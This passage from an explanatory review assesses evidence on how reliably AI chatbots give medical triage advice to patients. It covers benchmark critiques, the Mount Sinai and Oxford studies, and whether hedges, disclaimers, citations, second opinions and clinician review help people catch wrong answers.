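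OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers. This probably puts them at a serious disadvantage on HealthBench, which scores answers against a list, because a physician who writes two correct lines will miss most of the points on it. The Reddit comparison has a similar problem. Draelos and colleagues also criticise HealthBench for penalising a dangerous statement only if a physician thought to put it on the list.

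Average scores can also hide rare failures. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that the best models' average scores doubled within a year, but their worst-case performance is a third lower. The models were still unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for missing information.

OpenAI's later test, HealthBench Professional, covers questions that clinicians ask, so it is only indirect evidence about advice to patients. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports scores of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's product for clinicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 alone and 43.7 for physicians, who had unlimited time and web access. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 43.8 and Grok 4.20 scored 36.1.

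A score of 48.1 doesn't mean that half of the replies were wrong. *HealthBench Professional* says that OpenAI chose the examples partly because its own models found them difficult. That should have lowered the models' scores more than the physicians', so it can't explain why GPT-5.4 scored higher. Still, OpenAI both designed the test and sells GPT-5.4, and earning more points from a list doesn't show that a model makes dangerous mistakes less often.

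### An emergency test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool inside ChatGPT, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage advice (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*). They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble reaching care. Three physicians on the team used published guidelines to decide the correct level of urgency for each scenario.

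In 33 of 64 replies about emergencies (52%), the tool under-triaged the patient by advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. The study's supplement shows that the 64 replies concerned only two patients, one with worsening asthma and one with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. DHInsights (2026) reported the result as "under-triaging 52% of emergencies", which suggests a much wider range of cases than the researchers tested.

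| Emergency | Under-triaged replies |
|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 128 |

The tool missed 17% across all six emergencies. Choosing different emergencies could have produced almost any figure between 0% and 88%, so neither 52% nor 17% is a good estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

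The asthma failure is worrying because the chatbot's answer would look to a lay reader like a careful weighing of the evidence. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. ChatGPT Health identified warning signs in the test results, but its explanation was that he could still speak in full sentences and that the situation was not immediately life-threatening.

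The tool did better when the physicians accepted either a visit within 24 to 48 hours or the emergency department. Across twelve such scenarios, 99.5% of its replies were acceptable, although it usually chose the less urgent option. One scenario involved a patient with a swollen calf after long-haul travel, much like the invented woman with the possible clot.

The chatbot also often recommended seeing a doctor about problems that patients could have watched at home. It did so in 65% of replies about such problems, and in 95% when the patient gave only symptoms and history, as most users would. None of these replies recommended the emergency department. The result would mostly be unneeded appointments, which matter less to one patient than a missed emergency but could add up across millions of users.

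The tool was supposed to show a banner with a crisis line to people with suicidal thoughts, but it did so in 41 of 224 replies, which clearly shows that the banner was unreliable. Ramaswamy and colleagues also call the pattern inverted, because the banner appeared more often for people who had not thought of a method. The data don't clearly show an inversion, because the rates in the supplement's grouping were close (17% for people with a method in mind and 20% for the others) and almost all of the second group's banners came from a single scenario.

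Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, objected to the format of the test. The original researchers had told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to pick one of four letters, even if it would normally ask a question first. Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave an asthma case of their own to five newer models, 25 times with the letters and 25 times without.

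| Model | Advised emergency care, choosing a letter | Advised emergency care, own words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

For three of the models, the letters made all the difference. But the results changed when Fraile Navarro and colleagues used the Mount Sinai prompts word for word, letters included. GPT-5.2 then chose the emergency department for the asthma patient every time, in 16 versions of the symptoms-only case. ChatGPT Health had done so once in 16. If another OpenAI model could get the case right in the same format, the format can't be the whole explanation. (Claude Opus 4.6, which had been perfect on the other asthma case, managed only 7 of 16.)

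Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health, so they could not test what it would have advised in free text. They used AI models to write the scenarios and score the free-text replies, and the two scoring models were among the five tested. The models recommended the right level of care in 70.1% of replies to messages like those a patient might type, compared with 63.6% in the exam format, so a good deal of the error was not due to the format.

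### The Oxford trial

These tests score what a chatbot writes. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured what people decide after talking to one.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each. The scenarios covered bleeding around the brain, a clot in the lung, pneumonia, gallstones, kidney stone pain, ulcerative colitis, anaemia, tinnitus, hay fever and a cold. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider.

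Between August and October 2024, the researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the web), or whatever they would normally use at home. Participants imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each of the four groups supplied 600 responses.

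The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

Participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which works out to just under half of cases. No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in choosing the right level of care. All four groups chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and all tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

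Bean and colleagues conclude in their online summary that people are better off with a web search or their own judgement than with a chatbot. The trial supports this for naming the condition. For deciding where to go for care, which matters more for a patient's safety, it found neither harm nor benefit, but with 600 responses per group it could easily have missed a real difference of five percentage points.

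#### Where the information was lost

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in about 69% of conversations with participants. The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed, and only seven of these participants added more symptoms later. One person with gallstones did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

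In one pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which in that scenario were signs of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, although only the second person had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, an important clue. Still, a severe headache with a stiff neck should have been enough to prompt a question about how the headache began.

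The second loss, between the conversation and the final answer, was larger. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in at most 34.5% of final answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions. Shekar and colleagues found something similar when lay readers judged written answers, although here the participants could ask as many questions as they liked.

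People who had used GPT-4o named fewer relevant conditions than the control group and chose the right level of care no more often. Even so, they were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

#### Objections to the trial

The scoring for conditions may exaggerate the gap between the models and their users. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, so a model that names five conditions has more chances to be right than a participant who types one. The results for the level of care don't have this problem, and they show a much smaller gap, about 56% for the models alone and 43% for people.

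The models are also old. By October 2026, people were using chatbots several generations newer than GPT-4o, and the results of Xiao and colleagues suggest that these make fewer serious mistakes when given a clear question. A newer model that asks about the missing symptoms might recover much of the first loss. Better medical knowledge seems less likely to recover the second, since the participants often already had the right answer on the screen. Bean and colleagues call their results a lower bound and write that it is unclear whether better models would help real users or only widen the gap.

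Simulated patients did not reliably predict how real participants would do. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, far better than real people. Its success at identifying conditions also bore no relation to people's success across the scenarios. Performance on licensing exam questions didn't reliably predict people's results either. In several scenarios, a model answered more than 80% of related questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

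The human participants, who earned £2.25 each, were also role-playing, since none of them was ill. Someone with real chest pain would be more motivated but also more frightened, and would have to decide which sensations to report without a written description to copy from. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real patients leave things out, so tests with tidy scenarios probably understate the danger. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a real conversation also lets the chatbot ask questions. Participants in the Oxford trial could answer such questions and still did no better than people using a web search, though the chatbots may not have asked very good ones.

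### Real patients and reported harm

The closest evidence from real patients is about tools built for triage, not general-purpose chatbots. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a 2026 systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2% (9 of 581) to 17.2% (151 of 877). The study with the lowest rate counted only under-triage that could cause harm, which may explain much of the difference. Over-triage rates ranged from 8% to 29%.

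No study in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by the tools, but this is only somewhat reassuring. In the study with 151 under-triaged assessments, researchers individually reviewed 21 critical ones and found that none had compromised a patient's safety. With so few cases, that result is still compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 13%.

The review also includes some of the limited evidence on what patients do next. In one study, 53% of the patients whom a tool had classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have gone elsewhere or felt better, so this doesn't prove they ignored the advice, but a recommendation is clearly a poor guide to what a patient will do. In another study, only ten people received overly urgent advice, and 60% of them, presumably six people, said they intended to follow it.

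If people often disregard triage advice, some wrong answers will do less harm than the error rates suggest, but some right answers will also do less good. These effects may not cancel out, because advice to stay at home is easier to follow than advice to spend the night in an emergency department. People may therefore act on false reassurance more readily than on a correct warning.

Individual cases show that chatbot advice can contribute to harm. Draelos and colleagues mention an elderly man who was having a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the blood supply to the brain that can precede a stroke. ChatGPT falsely reassured him, which delayed his care. In another case, ChatGPT mistook shingles for ringworm. They also mention a man with rhabdomyolysis, a dangerous breakdown of muscle, whom ChatGPT reportedly saved by sending him to an emergency department.

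Most reports of this kind come from news outlets and social media, and even a large number of them can't show how often such things happen. Draelos and colleagues suspect that harm is underreported, because nobody is likely to search a patient's chat history just after a catastrophe. That seems right, and patients who recover after a chatbot solves a medical mystery have good reason to tell people about it. But newspapers are also keen on stories about dangerous AI, so it is hard to be sure whether harms or recoveries are overrepresented in public reports.

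### Compared with a search, a wait or nothing

An error rate of 3% or 10% is only meaningful when compared with what the person would have done otherwise. The Oxford trial is the best evidence on how chatbots compare with web search. People using 2024 chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and worse at naming conditions. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, most often the NHS's, which is free and well edited and so sets a high standard for comparison. People in a country without such a site might do worse with a search, and a chatbot could then look better.

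The comparison has also become harder to repeat. AI summaries were uncommon in search results when Bean and colleagues ran the trial. People who search for symptoms now often read an AI-written answer first, so a new trial would have to keep its control group from seeing these summaries. Otherwise, it would partly compare one chatbot with another.

Much less is known about how chatbots compare with waiting for an appointment or getting no advice at all. The effect of a wrong answer depends on what the patient would otherwise have done. In the Mount Sinai test, the asthma patient was wrongly told to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That reply could have killed him if he had been about to call an ambulance, but it would have got him to a doctor sooner if he had been planning to wait for his appointment the following week. Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the tool with guidelines, not with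 what people do without it. People make plenty of mistakes without a chatbot too, and the control group in the Oxford trial also tended to underestimate how urgent its problems were.

How useful a chatbot is also depends on what other care is available. One study in the 2026 review of triage tools found that patients reached appropriate care sooner during a surge of COVID-19, when a quick answer from a doctor was presumably hard to get. A chatbot that is sometimes wrong may well be better than no help at two in the morning, but it could be a poor substitute for a 24-hour nurse phone line.

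Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* advises people to seek care directly for symptoms such as chest pain and shortness of breath, but adds that the findings are no reason to abandon AI health tools. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* similarly separates triage from lower-stakes uses, such as translating medical jargon, summarising test results and preparing questions for a doctor. It also counts brainstorming possible causes of symptoms as low-stakes. That classification is reasonable if the patient takes the list to a doctor, but the Oxford participants had to choose from such lists themselves and did little better than chance.

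## Warnings, citations and clinician review as aids to checking

A chatbot's answer can include an estimate of how likely it is to be correct, a reminder that a chatbot is not a doctor, or links to sources. Readers can also get a second opinion, and some clinics have a clinician check each answer before the patient sees it. With all of these aids, someone still has to check the answer, and in tests people often did not.

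### Statements of uncertainty

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the main experiment on medical questions. In September 2023, the researchers gave 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no questions that few lay people could answer from memory, and let them use any resource they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had taken these answers almost unchanged from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and four of the eight were wrong.

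One group saw the answers unaltered. For the other two groups, half of the answers began with a hedge that was either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

| | No AI | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 58.4% | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% |
| Final answer was correct | 74.2% | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% |
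| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | – | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 |
| Wish to use the system (1 to 5) | – | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 |
| Said they searched the internet | 92.9% | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's agreement with the AI, confidence in its answers and wish to use it, and raised accuracy. They did not change people's views of the system's ability or honesty.

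The benefit came from the questions the AI answered wrongly. People who saw the AI's answers without hedges got 33.0% of these right, compared with 64.7% for people without the AI. Accuracy was 52.0% when the wrong answer carried a first-person hedge and 48.0% when the hedge was impersonal. Hedges therefore reduced the harm from wrong answers, but people without the AI still did better.

Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. The hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to look things up. In the first-person group, the share who said they had searched the internet rose from 23.0% for plain answers to 34.1% for hedged ones. Searching works for a factual question with an answer online, but the woman with the swollen calf can't look up whether her leg has a clot.

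The advantage of first-person hedges over impersonal ones is less certain than the paper's abstract suggests. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy, only in their wish to use the system. A hedge cut agreement from 84.7% to 70.9% in the impersonal group, a larger drop than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%).

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports far larger effects of wording. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% when it began "I'm fairly sure it's", and 88% when it began "I'm sure it's". The published figures are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. Kim and colleagues' hedges came before an explanation with links, which may have given people other reasons to believe the answer.

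There is little later evidence on medical answers. Denecke and Gabarron's survey doesn't provide it, because readers didn't perceive the survey's tentative answers as tentative. Four of the five researchers on the 2024 experiment worked at Microsoft. The company includes first-person hedges in its design guidance but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users.

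A hedge would be much more useful if it appeared mainly on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' answers often included hedges, but not reliably when the answers were wrong. Those models are now outdated, and current ones need to be tested for the same problem.

### General disclaimers

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured how often chatbots give a general disclaimer that they are not a medical professional and can't replace one. Between February and April 2025, they sent each of 500 common medical questions three times to 17 language models. The 2022 model gave a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers, the 2023 models in 12.4%, the 2024 models in 7.5% and the 2025 models in 0.97%.

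The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 2024 figure depends almost entirely on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The other models that year must have averaged between 1% and 3%, so without Gemini 1.5 Flash, most of the fall had already happened by 2024. The researchers used the models through programming interfaces, so they would have missed any notice that a company prints below its chat window.

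For medical images, the paper reports a similar fall in disclaimers, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure doesn't fit the paper's other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the image type, and the four 2025 models average about 10%.

Disclaimers were less common on topics where mistakes are most dangerous. Across all the models, they appeared in 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of those about medication safety, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment.

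Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, but they counted disclaimers and did not test whether seeing one changes what readers do. The nearest evidence comes from two experiments that were not about medical advice, and it is discouraging. In the experiment by Spearing and colleagues, a general warning about AI did little to stop a one-sided article from swaying readers. In the 2026 experiment on flattering chatbots, warning labels changed people's perceptions of the AI "but not its influence", according to the paper's title.

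Like an AI label, a disclaimer on every answer wouldn't help readers tell which answers are more likely to be wrong, even if everyone took it seriously. Readers who followed it would have to check every answer, and some might find that too much work and not check at all.

The results of Kim and colleagues allow a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose that a chatbot is right 90% of the time and that people respond to its hedges as they did in the experiment. The share of questions they would get right depends on where the hedges appear:

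| Hedges appear on | First-person hedge | Impersonal hedge |
|---|---|---|
| No answers | 87% | 89% |
| Every answer | 85% | 80% |
| Wrong answers only | 88% | 90% |

Hedging every answer makes people less accurate here, because they reject more right answers than wrong ones. In the experiment itself, where half of the answers were wrong, the same hedging made people more accurate. The calculation uses exploratory figures, and the smaller differences could be due to chance. A standard disclaimer that people have learned to skip would presumably help and harm less than a hedge does.

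Advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues did not count as a disclaimer, gives readers something to do. But if a chatbot gives this advice to everyone, it doesn't help them distinguish a minor illness, such as a cold, from a dangerous one, such as a blood clot.

### Citations

A link gives readers something specific to check. *When fluency outpaces provenance* lists three questions to ask about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the particular claim, and whether it suits the reader's situation and what they intend to do.

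*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* describes chatbots that cited articles and books that do not exist, or credited a claim to the wrong source. Many of the answers it covers included no references unless someone asked for them. A made-up reference is at least easy to detect, since a search for it should find nothing.

Checking whether a source supports a claim takes more work than checking whether the source exists. In a 2025 project called SourceCheckup, Wu and colleagues tested whether chatbots' citations supported their medical statements. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, they found that working links did not guarantee a fully supported answer, even from models that retrieve documents before writing. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* also warns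 that answers written from retrieved documents can contain false statements.

"Fully supported" is a demanding standard for a long answer. If each of ten statements independently had a hypothetical 95% chance of being supported by its source, the whole answer would be fully supported only about 60% of the time (0.95^10). So a reader who opens one link and finds that it supports its statement has learned little about the other nine.

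Readers will find it hardest to check whether a source fits their situation. Suppose the chatbot tells the woman with the swollen calf to rest her leg and cites a hospital's page on muscle strains. The page exists and recommends rest for a strain. But she can't learn from it whether she has a strain, and the answer cites nothing about a clot, which the chatbot should have treated as a serious possibility.

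Citations also don't help readers who don't open them. Kim and colleagues recorded clicks and asked people what they had used. In the three groups with AI answers, people clicked a link for 31% to 35% of questions but said they had relied on their own reading of the linked sources for 64% to 72%. Some may have counted reading the titles as reading the sources. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "I assumed it was the right answer."

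These people were paid to work on questions about strangers, so patients might click more often. But what people did differed from what they reported, which is a reason for caution about surveys of checking habits. In one such survey, Alzghaibi asked Saudi patients where they turn to clarify health information. About 58% named a general search engine such as Google, 8% a trusted physician and 6% a national health phone line. The question covered health information from any source, so the results don't show how often people check a chatbot's answer. Respondents may also have reported what they think they ought to do.

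In open comments, some of the same patients wrote that they trust a chatbot more when its advice matches what medical professionals recommend. That is a sensible test if they get the professional's advice separately from the chatbot, but few of them said they usually check with a physician.

### Second opinions

For a factual question, a web search can be a good check. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, nearly all of the people without the AI searched the internet, and they got 74.2% of the questions right. Only 19.1% of the people given plain AI answers searched. They seem to have used the AI's answer in place of a search that could have corrected it.

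Searchers also did worse on the four questions that the AI had answered wrongly, getting 64.7% right, compared with 77.9% on the four it had answered correctly. With so few questions, the difference may be chance, but it is what one would expect if some questions are harder for everybody.

Having separate authors is not enough to make errors independent. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, describe a 1986 experiment in which 27 independently written versions of a computer program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

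Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of how to measure the overlap. Of 1,000 cases, a clinician alone is wrong in 80, a model alone in 60, and both in 15. The clinician's error rate is then 9.5% and the model's 7.5%. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about

1,000 × 0.095 × 0.075 = 7 cases

The actual number of cases where both are wrong, 15, is about twice that. Agreement between the two would still be good evidence that an answer is right. They are both right in 845 cases, and even if they made the same mistake every time both were wrong, only 15 of the 860 answers they agreed on would be wrong. That is 1.7%, compared with 7.5% for the model alone.

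The second opinion could come from another chatbot that also errs in 75 cases, 60 of them with the same wrong answer as the first. The two would then agree 970 times and be wrong in 60 of those. Their agreement would make the patient more confident, even though it lowers the chance of error only from 7.5% to 6.2%.

Real pairs of chatbots probably fall between these examples. The four that Draelos and colleagues tested shared more failures than chance would produce, but far fewer than they could have. Amoei and colleagues also cite a comparison of physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases, in which the models' errors were more like each other's than like the physicians'. A doctor's second opinion is therefore likely to add more than another chatbot's, even if the doctor and the chatbot are equally accurate.

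The way a person asks can also make a second opinion less independent. In one trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, a model listed every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered before. These figures come from a later analysis of 58 cases, but the difference is very large. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, warn that patients who mention the diagnosis they favour may steer a chatbot towards it. Someone who wants an independent answer should describe the symptoms again without mentioning the first chatbot's answer.

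Readers can also ask a chatbot to find fault with an answer, but this seems to work badly for omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models the transcript of a consultation and a note about it, and asked them to score the note. The researchers had removed a fact from some notes and added or altered one in others. Guessing would rank the flawed note below the intact one 50% of the time. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the models did so 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one was missing.

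Rewording the request did not produce a usable check. Having the model list the facts from the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped. The best version flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of intact ones. The lead author works for a company, Composo. The study covers clinical notes, not answers to patients. A patient's question has no transcript to compare with, so the models might do even worse at checking those answers. A reader could borrow the method by asking a second chatbot what a good answer to the question should cover, then comparing that list with the first answer. Nobody seems to have tested whether this helps lay readers.

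AI checks may do better on a narrow task. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports that a model's verdicts on answers to surgical questions closely matched physicians' verdicts. But the paper warns that errors may be correlated when one AI evaluates another, and that a model may favour its own output.

### Review by a clinician

Many writers on medical chatbots recommend that a clinician check every answer. According to TechTarget, researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, concluded that AI can usefully draft replies to patients only if a clinician reads them before they go out. Clinicians have the knowledge that lay readers lack, so their review ought to be the best safeguard.

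Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 test of how well clinician review works, in which Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. Four drafts contained errors. One misspelled a drug's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis as a stomach bug.

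In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four faulty AI-generated drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited. Only one physician corrected all four. Five noticed the error in the case of a child who could have died. Yet 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy, and 75% considered them safe to use.

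With so few physicians, the rates are imprecise. If 13 of 20 miss an error, the true share could be from about 43% to 82%. It is also unclear how many of these misses the drafts caused, because some physicians might have overlooked the clot when writing their own reply. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts contained an error, which is probably far more than a clinic would see. Biro and colleagues suggest that people grow less watchful as a system becomes more reliable, in which case physicians would miss an even larger share of errors in practice.

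Suppose, as in the test of ChatGPT-5.5 by Xiao and colleagues, that 33 of 1,000 answers contain a major safety error, and that a physician reviews each answer. If physicians miss two-thirds of the errors, 22 will still reach patients. Review would stop the other 11, so it is well worth doing, but it is far from a guarantee of safety.

Other experiments found that wrong advice from AI misleads experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. When a later suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Amoei and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which wrong recommendations from a language model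 lowered physicians' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the physicians had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

Physicians' accounts of how they check answers may help explain this. In interviews in the United States and the Netherlands for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians mentioned using their own knowledge and gut feeling, rereading, asking the model further questions and looking at its references. Gut feeling should catch an answer that looks strange, but it is less useful when a fluent reply about a stomach bug is wrong, because that reply looks like many correct ones the physician has seen.

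Fox and colleagues, citing planted-error work by Biro's group, write that physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Physicians may be better than AI checkers in this respect, though both rates were low. The finding is unexpected because omissions ought to be particularly hard to catch. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) points out that a busy clinician has to go beyond the patient's message and run through another checklist to notice them.

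*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, provides more reassuring evidence from practice. It compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could barely tell the notes apart, so physicians were evidently not copying the chatbot wholesale. But this result would not reveal an occasional wrong suggestion that a physician accepted, and the physicians were seeing the patients themselves.

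Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, had nine ophthalmologists answer 144 questions about cataract surgery, sometimes from scratch and sometimes from an AI draft. Besides correcting errors, the doctors did much of their editing to adapt generic answers to local practice and to what their patients expected. Telling the AI what to change took less effort than editing the text directly, but it introduced new errors.

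Clinician review takes time. Shryock's *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* reports on a Dartmouth study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians. AI drafts were often too long, skipped follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate details. Correcting them often took more work than they saved.

Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's. This should protect them from the model's mistakes, but nobody has yet tested the full proposal in a working clinic. It also conflicts with the reason for having AI draft messages, since a physician who has already worked out what to tell the patient has done most of the job.

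When people consult a chatbot at home, no clinician reviews the answer before they read it. They would have to contact a doctor to have it checked, and many of them asked the chatbot to find out whether they needed to contact one.
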